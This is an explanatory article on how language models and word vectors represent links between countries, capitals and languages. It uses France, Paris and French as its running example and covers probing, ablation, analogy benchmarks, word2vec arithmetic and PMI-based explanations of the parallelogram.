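# How Language Models Link Countries, Capitals and Languages: The Paris, France, French Case

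## What the Paris, France, French case tests

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it picks up facts as a by-product. Given the words "the capital of France is", nearly every recent model continues with "Paris", although no programmer entered that fact. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until the predictions were good, and the fact is stored somewhere among those weights, with no label to show where. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the weights produce a particular answer, and researchers in the field often study facts about countries.

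Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used three such prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*: "the capital of France is" (Paris), "most people in France speak" (French) and "France is on the continent of" (Europe). The subject is always France, and only the relation changes. A relation is the link between the subject and the answer, such as "capital of" or "language of". France and its capital, language, currency and similar facts form a country family.

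A model could get all three right in at least two ways. It might form one internal representation of France, which separate machinery for capitals, languages and continents then uses. Or it might have stored each sentence more or less separately, so that "the capital of France is" calls up "Paris" much as "once upon a" calls up "time", and the three answers share no representation of France. Both arrangements give the same answers, but they can be told apart by altering the inside of the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would change at most one answer, whereas an edit to a shared representation should change them all. Replacing France with China inside a running model tests this. An older form of the question goes back to word2vec, a 2013 method that gave each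 word a single vector and let researchers do sums such as Paris − France + Italy.

The result may be mixed, because a model could use the same representation of France to recall the country's capital and its currency, and still keep a shortcut for a sentence as common as the one about Paris.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words like France and Paris usually get one token each, while a rare name may take several. Each token starts out as a vector, often a list of a few thousand numbers, which encodes little besides which token it is. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

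A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It adds to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and m(ℓ) is what its feed-forward part (often called the MLP) contributes. The sequence of hidden states at a token is called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

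Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. In "the capital of France is", the model has to produce "Paris" at the last token, "is", whose first hidden state contains nothing about France. Attention heads must therefore bring information from the earlier words, and at some point the model must get from France to Paris. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, summarise earlier work that places this step in feed-forward layers about halfway up the model, at the last token of the subject's name.

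In models that predict the next token, information flows only from earlier words to later ones. When a prompt begins with "France", the hidden states at that word are therefore identical whatever question follows. This shared representation of France follows from the model's design, and it remains an open question whether the later computation for each relation uses it.

Researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states along which some piece of information varies, because the individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves. If v is a vector of length 1 along such a direction, the dot product v · h measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions, or to small groups of them, is called the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a direction that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such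 as mentions of France. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading information out of a model.

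### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Suppose a researcher collects hidden states at the names of forty countries and trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to output each country's language. If the probe scores well, the language can be read from those hidden states, at least by this probe. But the probe may have memorised that France goes with French, in which case its score isn't evidence that the model links the two. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task in which the researcher gives the words random labels, trains the probe again, and sees whether it does nearly as well. Testing the probe on countries absent from its training also helps. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the model and lists the highest-scoring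 words.

Even a flawless probe leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene. Ablation removes a direction,

h′ = h − (v · h) v

and lets the remaining layers run on from h′. If the right answer becomes less likely, the model was probably relying on something along v. Steering adds or amplifies a direction in order to push the output towards a chosen answer. A swap takes one concept's component out of the hidden state and puts another's in its place, and patching copies an entire hidden state from one run of the model into another.

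Probing a hidden state and intervening on it can give conflicting results, in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of conflict in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the hidden states at the objects, but patching those states did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes found little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that matter to a probe on a language model with the features that the model's output is sensitive to. Ablating features that belonged to both groups flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number chosen at random.

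*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case closer to France. The researchers gave a model eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and four kinds of task based on them. They could read the name of the language from the hidden states about equally often in all four kinds of task. Swapping it for another language changed the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect a foreign sentence in it.

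Interventions also have weaknesses. Ablation can damage the model generally, which is why it is compared with ablating random features. Strong steering can force out a particular word, since a vector that simply raises the probability of "Beijing" will produce "Beijing" whatever the prompt asks. Testing several relations for the same subject helps detect this problem. If the same edit produces "Beijing" after the capital prompt and "Chinese" after the language prompt, it cannot simply be inserting the word "Beijing".

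### Why researchers use countries

Researchers use this case for practical reasons. The answers are short, often a single token, so a researcher can read the model's probability for "Paris" directly without judging a paragraph of prose. Because the answers appear often in ordinary text, even small models get them right, and anyone can check them. Nearly two hundred countries have the same set of relations, so researchers can test a method on countries they didn't use to build it.

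*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a collection of cloze tests (sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Dante was born in ___"). Its largest part covered 41 relations, with one handwritten template for each. Every answer was a single token, which the model had to rank above about 21,000 other candidates. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, ranked the right word first in 74.5% of cases for one-to-one relations, 34.2% for many-to-one relations, where several subjects share one answer, and 24.3% for many-to-many relations.

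The one-to-one group consisted entirely of questions about capitals. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) breaks it down into 703 questions asking for the capital of a place and 234 asking the reverse. These questions are also hard to answer by lucky guessing. A baseline that always gave a relation's most frequent answers got under 2% of them right, compared with about 24% for the many-to-one relations.

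LAMA scores did not distinguish recall from good guesses. Poerner and colleagues found that BERT-base named French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. After they removed the questions whose answers could be guessed from names or shared wording, BERT-base's score on native languages fell from 72.2% to 45.8%.

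Whether models get the answers right has since become a much less interesting question for well-known countries. Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and it made no mistakes. Harder phrasing still lowers accuracy. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested nine models with prompts that mention a country in passing, as someone's travel destination, and then ask about it. Recall of capitals was among the worst affected, while recall of continents held steady. They suspect continents were easier because there are so few to choose from. If they are right, a correct "Europe" is weaker evidence of recall than a correct "Paris".

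### Other ways to arrive at Paris and French

France is familiar, but as a test it is close to the worst case, because several things coincide there that other countries keep apart.

| Country | Capital | Other famous city | Languages | What the case pulls apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | none of equal fame | French | very little |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos | English (official); Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and others | capital and largest city; language and nationality |
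| Austria | Vienna | Salzburg | German | language and nationality; language and country |
| Switzerland | Bern | Zürich, Geneva | German, French, Italian, Romansh | capital and famous city; country and any single language |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | English | capital and famous city; language and nationality |

The word "French" can name a language or a nationality, or describe things from France, such as cheese and films. A direction that makes a model more likely to produce "French" might track any of these meanings. Austria separates the language from the other two, because the word for its people and products is "Austrian", but their language is German.

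France and French also look alike, so a model could guess the language from the country's spelling, as a person who had never heard of Japan could guess Japanese. Poerner and colleagues removed the simplest cases by deleting every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as Luxembourg, whose capital is also called Luxembourg. This removed 169 of the 703 questions about capitals, and BERT-large's score fell from 67.0% on the full set to 57.5% on the rest. On questions about official languages, the score fell only from 61.5% to 60.5%. These results are limited evidence about France, however, because "French" is not contained in "France" and the filter therefore keeps that question.

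A model may also answer "Paris" because Paris and France often occur together in ordinary text. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT could have learned which words go together without understanding them. The wording of the prompt alone can also produce an answer. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "London" to "Adam Doe was born in" because London often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is. They examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as cases of recall, and judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on such shortcuts. The prompts cover far more than countries, so the count doesn't show that the Paris answer relies on a shortcut, but it does mean that a correct completion needs further testing.

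Paris is both France's capital and its most famous city, so a model that always answered with the most famous city would get it right. Nigeria is a better test because its capital, Abuja, is less famous than Lagos. Deng and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B gave Abuja 85% and Lagos 11%. For China, it gave Beijing 97% and Shanghai, the larger city, 0.23%. So the model distinguishes capitals from big cities. Lagos's fame may not fully explain its 11%, since it was Nigeria's capital until 1991 and a good deal of older text still calls it the capital.

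Countries and languages do not match one to one. When asked for the official language of Mauritius, BERT-large gave English a probability of about 55% and French about 41%, based on the log probabilities that Petroni and colleagues report. The correct answer in LAMA is English. Most Mauritians speak Creole at home, so "the official language of" and "most people there speak" are different relations, even though the answer for France is French in both cases. Shared languages also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher replaces Germany with Austria inside a model, the language answer can stay "German" whether or not the edit worked, so only a change in the capital from Berlin to Vienna can show that it did.

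## Adding and subtracting word vectors

Word2vec came out four years before the first transformer and is much simpler than a language model. Training produces one vector for each word, so "France" has the same vector in every sentence. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to train it. The first, continuous bag-of-words, averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and uses the average to predict the missing word. The second, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict the words around it, up to ten places away. With either method, words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "France" is close to the one for "Italy".

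The differences between vectors turned out to carry information too. Mikolov and colleagues subtracted France from Paris, added Italy, and found Rome near the result. If

Paris − France ≈ Rome − Italy

then the four words form the corners of a parallelogram, and the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same wherever it starts. That would be an economical way to store a relation, with one vector for "capital of" in place of a separate entry for every country.

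Word2vec can test whether a relation looks the same from one country to the next. Spelling can't give away the answer, because word2vec treats every word as an indivisible unit. But it has only one vector for France, so it can't show whether a model uses the same representation of France for several questions.

### The sum in small numbers

Real word2vec vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody can label most of them. The invented vectors below have four labeled numbers each to make the sum easy to follow.

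| Word | French things | Italian things | City | Language or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| French | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Italian | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Subtracting France from Paris gives (0, 0, 2, −1), a vector for "more of a city, less of a people". The French part has cancelled out. Adding this offset to Italy gives

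Paris − France + Italy = (1, 5, 3, 0)

No word sits exactly at that point, so the next step is to look for the nearest one. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. For the six words the similarities to (1, 5, 3, 0) are Italy 0.93, Rome 0.91, Italian 0.68, Paris 0.54, France 0.42 and French 0.29.

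So the nearest word is Italy, which was one of the inputs. Mikolov and colleagues exclude the three input words from the search, and without Italy, Paris and France, the nearest word is Rome. For the language, French − France + Italy comes to (1, 5, 0, 3), whose similarity is 0.99 to Italian and 0.93 to Italy, so Italian is the nearest word even if the inputs are not excluded.

### Accuracy by relation

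Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 8,869 semantic questions, about things such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, about things such as plurals. An answer counts as correct only if the nearest word is exactly the expected one. Their best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of news, got 66.1% of the semantic questions right. Averaging the offset over ten example pairs instead of taking it from one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Their published examples include some errors, such as "tapas" when the offset from "Japan" to "sushi" was added to "France".

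They did not report a separate score for each relation, but Levy and Goldberg (2014) did in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, using word2vec vectors of 600 numbers trained on English Wikipedia. Levy and Goldberg combined the similarities by multiplying and dividing, which scored 66.7% overall, against 62.7% for adding and subtracting.

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced a later benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, including one for languages. Their scores for capitals and languages come from vectors they made by counting which words occur near each other, then compressing the counts with a method called SVD. They tried seven limits on how far apart the words could be, and the table gives the range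 of scores across them.

| Relation | Example pair | Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | Athens, Greece | word2vec | 90.5% |
| Capitals worldwide | Abuja, Nigeria | word2vec | 77.6% |
| Nationality adjectives | Albania, Albanian | word2vec | 89.4% |
| Currencies | Algeria, dinar | word2vec | 14.6% |
| Capitals (BATS) | Athens, Greece | compressed counts | 69–79% |
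| Languages (BATS) | Bolivia, Spanish | compressed counts | 17–29% |

The first four rows and the last two use different vectors and scoring, so scores can only be safely compared within each group. Even so, the contrast between nationality adjectives and languages is striking, because France → French would fit either set. The nationality set mostly pairs each country with its own adjective. The language set pairs Bolivia and Peru with Spanish, and a step from a country to its nationality adjective won't lead from either country to Spanish. A high score on France → French in the nationality set is therefore evidence about the nationality word, but little evidence of whether the vectors link France to the language people speak there.

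Gladkova and colleagues point out that the two sets of capital questions make up 56.72% of Mikolov's semantic questions, so a high overall semantic score largely reflects success on capitals. In their tests, GloVe, a rival to word2vec, averaged 80.4% on Mikolov's questions and 28.5% on BATS.

The mistakes show what the sum is doing. Levy and Goldberg noticed that if all vectors have length 1, finding the word x nearest to Paris − France + Italy is the same as finding the x that maximises

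cos(x, Italy) − cos(x, France) + cos(x, Paris)

The search is for a word similar to Italy and to Paris but not to France. One large similarity can outweigh the other two. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ___", the vectors gave Mosul, another Iraqi city. The correct answer, Iraq, was more similar to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130), but less similar to Baghdad (0.631 against 0.755). Other errors were a kind of default answer, such as "Slovak", which came up 39 times as a wrong answer in the nationality set.

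Levy and Goldberg also found that plain counts of neighbouring words, with no neural network, beat word2vec on well-known capitals, reaching 99.4% accuracy. This suggests that the regularity is already in the text.

### The excluded input words

The rule that excludes the question words as answers strongly affects the results. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors on Mikolov's questions without this rule. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one the offset had been added to (Italy, in the sum above). In another 5%, it was the second word of the example pair (here, Paris), so at most about 2% of the answers could have been right.

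Linzen concedes that a person solving the puzzle would not answer "Italy" either, so the rule is harmless if the aim is to solve analogies. But it makes the score a misleading measure of the geometry, because it can produce a correct answer even when the offset contributes little. If the offset is short, the result hardly moves away from Italy. With Italy barred, the answer is then the word closest to Italy, and if that happens to be Rome, the question counts as solved.

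Linzen tested how well one can do by ignoring the example pair and taking the nearest neighbour of the third word. This got 70% of noun plurals right, because "bananas" is about the closest word to "banana". Across the whole test, for one set of vectors, the full method scored 60%, Paris + Italy without the subtraction about 31%, and Italy alone about 24%. Nearness therefore accounts for a good part of the success, but not all of it. The share depends on the vectors. With vectors built from words up to ten places away, rather than two, the version without subtraction explained much more of the accuracy on capitals and nationalities.

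He also ran each question backwards. If Paris − France equals Rome − Italy, accuracy should be the same in both directions. On well-known capitals, it fell from 90% when going from capital to country, the order in which the benchmark lists its pairs (Athens, Greece), to 53% when going from country to capital. The famous example, Paris − France + Italy = Rome, goes in the less accurate direction, from country to capital.

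Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on BATS with GloVe vectors. Allowing the input words as answers lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 10.8% on general knowledge, the group that includes capitals and languages, and from 26.1% to 6.0% over all 40 relations. The method got 1.3% of questions right when the similarity between the third word and the right answer was below 0.1, and 85.5% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

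A little geometry shows what these failures mean. Write o for the offset from the example pair, Paris − France, and t for the step the question needs, Rome − Italy. The point Italy + o is closer to Rome than to Italy only if

o · t > |t|² / 2

that is, if o covers more than half the distance from Italy to Rome, measured along the line between them. (For word vectors of equal length, cosine similarity gives the same ranking.) In the invented example o · t is 11 and |t|² is 27, so the Paris offset covers 41% of the way to Rome and Italy wins. The French offset covers 70% of the way to Italian. Linzen's 93% then means, roughly, that an offset from one pair usually covers less than half of the step another pair needs. It could still point in a useful direction, and with the input words out of the way a useful direction is often enough.

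Researchers disagree somewhat about why the offsets fall short. Rogers and colleagues think they are typically too small to move the third word anywhere, in which case the parallelogram might have the right shape but the wrong size. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) says that the offset does move the word, but away from every other word in the vocabulary, because offsets from different pairs are not similar enough. On this account, there is hardly a parallelogram at all.

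Rogers and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the offset. It trains a classifier on known members of the target class, such as capitals, and then finds the word closest to Italy that is classified as a capital. On general knowledge it scored 45.1% with the input words excluded and 44.5% with them allowed, so excluding them made little difference. Although this method learns from many pairs and the offset method uses only one, the result suggests that word vectors can contain a fact such as Rome being the capital of Italy without encoding it as a fixed offset from the country.

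### Why shared languages break the parallelogram

For languages there is a further problem, and better training text would not solve it. Germany and Austria share German. If the step between a country and its language were exactly the same for both,

Germany − German = Austria − German

then adding German to both sides gives

Germany = Austria

If the step from country to language were exact, Germany and Austria would have the same vector, because both map to German. If the capital step were exact too, Berlin and Vienna would also have the same vector. An exact currency step would give France and Germany the same vector, because both use the euro, and with an exact language step, French and German would then have the same vector too.

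Real offsets are only approximately equal, which loosens the result but doesn't remove it. Suppose every country − language offset lies within a distance ε of some common vector r. Then Germany = German + r + e₁ and Austria = German + r + e₂, where neither error is longer than ε. Subtracting gives

|Germany − Austria| = |e₁ − e₂| ≤ 2ε

The error must be at least half the distance between the two countries. That may be tolerable for two neighbours that appear in similar texts, but Portugal and Brazil also share a language and otherwise have much less in common.

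The direction of the question matters when countries share a language. German can be the nearest word to the results for both Germany and Austria. In the other direction, adding a fixed step to German leads to a single point, which can't be both Germany and Austria. Linzen found a gap of this kind with American cities and states. City-to-state questions scored 69% and state-to-city questions scored 17%, a drop he attributed to many cities sharing one state.

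The way analogy tests are scored makes languages look even worse. Given "Peru is to Spanish as Bolivia is to ___", the right answer is Spanish, but the usual rule excludes it because it is already in the question. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy was about 60% when the answers in the two pairs had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, and 10% when it was 0.9 or higher, where the two answers can be the same word. The low accuracy for languages in BATS (17–29%) is therefore partly due to the test. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the parallelogram with people's judgements of which word pairs are alike. It also found that the parallelogram suits some relations better than others, and that this limit is partly due to the geometry of vector spaces.

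### The same sum inside Llama 2

A transformer has no single vector for Paris, since the hidden state at that word varies with the layer and the preceding words. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried word-vector arithmetic on such hidden states in Llama-2-7b, a 2023 Meta model that is small and dated by current standards. They put each word at the end of a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens" and "She travelled to Greece", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest neighbour.

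Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47% with the unmodified hidden states and 80% after a transformation. The paper's abstract doesn't say which task these figures measure, and the body never repeats them. They appear straight after the Athens example, which suggests that they refer to capitals, but they could be averages over several relations. It is safer to quote them to show the size of the improvement than as Llama's score on capitals.

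Feucht and colleagues suspected that the raw hidden states did poorly because they hold so much information besides meaning. The hidden state at "boat" may also encode that the word starts with b, is in lower case and rhymes with "coat". To filter out this other information, they used attention heads in the model that copy earlier words in a text. Feucht's group had previously sorted these heads into token induction heads, which copy the exact tokens, and concept induction heads, which copy what a word means.

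When a head copies something from a hidden state h, it does so in two steps. Its value matrix V squeezes h, which in this model has 4,096 numbers, into a much shorter vector, and its output matrix O expands that vector back to full length, ready to be added to the residual stream. The product OVh is what this head would pass on from h. Feucht and colleagues took the 80 strongest concept heads and added up their matrices:

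L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They multiplied every hidden state by L before doing the sum. Because L is a matrix,

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) = L(Athens − Greece + China)

so the transformation doesn't alter the arithmetic. What changes is which differences count when looking for the nearest neighbour. If the concept heads ignore spelling, L shrinks differences in spelling towards zero, and two hidden states that agree in meaning end up close together. Most of L turned out to be unnecessary. When the researchers kept only its 256 strongest dimensions out of 4,096, accuracy held up.

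The result shows that the weights of heads that copy meaning pick out a part of the hidden state where countries and capitals line up fairly well. It can't show that Llama does this subtraction when someone asks it for the capital of China, because the researchers didn't change anything inside a running model. Llama also doesn't carry out L as a step, since the 80 heads may sit in different layers and the model never applies them all to one hidden state.

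To check whether any set of attention heads would have helped, the researchers repeated the test with the sum over all heads in the model and with the top 80 token heads. For capitals and for family words such as uncle and aunt, the concept heads did better than both of these and the raw hidden states. For changes of spelling, such as code to coding, the token heads did best.

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama five worked examples in a prompt and let it answer normally. On capitals, the arithmetic with concept heads was as accurate as the prompted model. This is impressive, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary and the arithmetic only from the words in the task. Mikolov's 506 questions on well-known capitals come from 23 pairs, so there are 46 candidates. However, Feucht and colleagues report that a wrong answer was often one of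 the input words, so they seem to have left those words among the candidates. In that respect their test is stricter than Mikolov's.

Vector arithmetic failed on several tasks. Opposites can't form a parallelogram, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, so the two words would need the same vector. Feucht and colleagues suggest that other failures come from many-to-one relations, such as the one between a word and its first letter, which thousands of words share. Matching national parks to places also failed, perhaps because the model doesn't encode such a complicated relation directly in its hidden states. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to pay in" in front, probably because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as money by itself.

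Their tasks cover capitals, currencies and nationality adjectives such as Brazil and Brazilian, but none pairs a country with its language. They therefore don't test France → French in Llama as a country-language pair, the one form in which an exact parallelogram has to fail.

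## Why text statistics produce these regularities

Word2vec places Paris − France near Rome − Italy, although Mikolov and colleagues did not program it to do so. Plain counts of neighbouring words contain the same pattern, so an explanation has to start with which words occur near which others.

The standard measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

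PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring words consists of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the probabilities of each word separately. If "Paris" occurs near "metro" eight times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 8. A PMI of zero means that two words occur near each other as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

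### From counts to vectors

The usual version of skip-gram learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. For every real pair in the text, training makes k fake pairs by combining the same word with random others. Every word w and every context word c has a vector. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real by taking the dot product w · c and mapping it to the range from 0 to 1.

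Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products make these estimates as good as possible. Suppose a pair turns up n times as a real pair and about m times as a fake one. The best estimate is then n / (n + m), which corresponds to a dot product of log(n / m). Since m is k times the number of meetings that chance predicts,

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

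A table with a row for every word and a column for every context word could hold each pair's PMI minus log k. Training adjusts two sets of short vectors to make their dot products reproduce the table, which is called matrix factorisation.

The match is only approximate. Levy and Goldberg's table for Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns, far too many for vectors of a few hundred numbers to reproduce exactly. With k = 5, word2vec missed the best possible value of its training objective by 36% when vectors had 500 numbers, and by 7% when they had 1,000. The vectors also can't match the PMI of word pairs that never occur together, which is log 0, or minus infinity. Training penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones, so the vectors probably fit the table better for Paris than for a capital that few people write about.

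### How a parallelogram appears

Suppose that a word's neighbours depend on which nation the word belongs to and whether it names a country or a capital, and that these two effects multiply. For the context word "Louvre", for example, suppose that belonging to France multiplies the chance rate by 16 and belonging to Italy leaves it unchanged, while naming a country halves it and naming a capital doubles it. France then occurs near "Louvre" at 16 × ½ = 8 times the chance rate, and Paris at 16 × 2 = 32 times. The table gives invented ratios of this kind for three context words, with their base-2 logarithms in brackets.

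| Context word | France | Paris | Italy | Rome | Paris − France (logs) | Rome − Italy (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | 8 (3) | 32 (5) | ½ (−1) | 2 (1) | 2 | 2 |
| metro | ½ (−1) | 8 (3) | ½ (−1) | 8 (3) | 4 | 4 |
| pasta | 1 (0) | ½ (−1) | 16 (4) | 8 (3) | −1 | −1 |

The raw ratios for "Louvre" differ by 24 between Paris and France and by only 1.5 between Rome and Italy. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the "French" part cancels in one subtraction, the "Italian" part cancels in the other, and both leave the same step from country to capital. If this holds for every context word, then replacing each PMI with its dot product (log k cancels too) gives

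(Paris − France − Rome + Italy) · c = 0 for every c

The context vectors of a large vocabulary normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Therefore, Paris − France = Rome − Italy.

This argument requires only that France and Paris differ in their other neighbouring words in the same way as Italy and Rome do. France and Paris need not occur near each other.

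The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that the effects of "French" and "capital" multiply. The Louvre is in Paris, so the word "Louvre" is more strongly associated with "Paris" than those two effects would predict, and "Rome" has no matching association with it. Thousands of such exceptions could leave the offsets roughly parallel but not equal, which would fit the poor scores that Linzen and others found when they allowed the input words as answers.

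Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, credit *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) with deriving the parallelogram from equal ratios of this kind, provided the vectors reproduce the PMI table in full. *Analogies Explained* (2019) starts from paraphrase, where one word can replace several, as "Rome" might replace "Italy" and "capital" together, and gives explicit terms for the error that remains when the paraphrase is imperfect. Neither derivation explains why text should have equal ratios.

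### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues propose an explanation that treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine. They assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the ratios multiply, as in the table above, and the parallelogram is exact however strong or weak each attribute is.

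Their smallest example has four words and two attributes. With France, Paris, Italy and Rome in place of their man, woman, king and queen, and leaving out a common scale factor, the vectors are

France = (1, −√s₁, −√s₂)
Paris = (1, −√s₁, +√s₂)
Italy = (1, +√s₁, −√s₂)
Rome = (1, +√s₁, +√s₂)

where s₁ is the strength of the nation attribute and s₂ the strength of the country-or-capital attribute. Paris − France + Italy gives exactly the vector for Rome. If the vectors had only their first two numbers, France and Paris would be identical, and so would Italy and Rome, so the sum could not single out a capital.

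These vectors come from the raw ratios, without the logarithm, and adding a fourth number to them breaks the equality between Rome and Paris − France + Italy. The fourth number is √(s₁s₂) times the product of the two signs, so it is +√(s₁s₂) for Rome but −3√(s₁s₂) for Paris − France + Italy. The logarithm contains no such product, so the equality still holds for longer vectors. Korchinski and colleagues tested both kinds of vectors on Mikolov's questions, using Wikipedia text and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They found that vectors built from logarithms did better than vectors built from raw ratios, and kept their accuracy as the vectors grew longer.

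Real vocabularies contain a tiny share of the possible combinations of attributes. In a simulation with 12 binary attributes, which allow 4,096 possible words, the researchers kept a random 15% of the words and added noise to the ratios. The analogies came out almost perfectly once the vectors had at least 12 numbers. The model also accounts for an odd earlier finding that an analogy survives when researchers remove its own word pairs from the data. Korchinski and colleagues blanked the cells for each relation's pairs in a table of Wikipedia word co-occurrences, and accuracy barely dropped. France–Paris is one cell in a very large table, and the other cells are enough to place both words. So for word vectors, the parallelogram does not depend only on Paris and France being mentioned together.

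Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings as a limitation, and "French" is one such word. Shared languages cause a worse problem. In the model, every combination of attributes has its own word, so the language of Germany and the language of Austria would need separate words. English has only "German", which appears near a mixture of the words that would have appeared near each. Mixing adds the frequencies before the logarithm is taken, so the logarithm no longer turns the factors into a sum.

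### From the best solution to the trained one

So far, this section has described the solution that training is meant to reach, but real training might stop elsewhere. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's objective with a simpler formula that is close to it when the vectors are small. The simplified version behaved much like word2vec in tests, and Karkada and colleagues could work out on paper how its vectors change throughout training, using only the word statistics and the training settings. They found that the vectors pick up independent groups of directions one after another. In the four-word example, the model would learn the stronger attribute first, and France and Paris would share a vector until it learned the second.

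Language models predict the next word instead of judging pairs of words. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis to a simplified model of this task. In that model, concepts emerge as the principal components of the training data, the directions along which its statistics vary most. Real transformers may be less predictable. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that on an artificial task, transformers first learned individual facts, then learned to chain them, and only later learned to solve analogies, after their representations of entities in different categories had lined up geometrically. Whether they learned to solve analogies depended heavily on the data and on settings such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and larger models were not reliably better.

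In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) also found that weight decay matters. They trained a network to take a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, compress it into a much shorter vector, and recover it. Under strong compression, words that occur together got similar vectors, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. Milder compression weakened the clusters of related words, but weight decay restored them. The experiment included no analogies, but it suggests that the parallelogram is one of several shapes that text statistics can produce in vectors, and that these shapes may be of little use to a model with plenty of dimensions.

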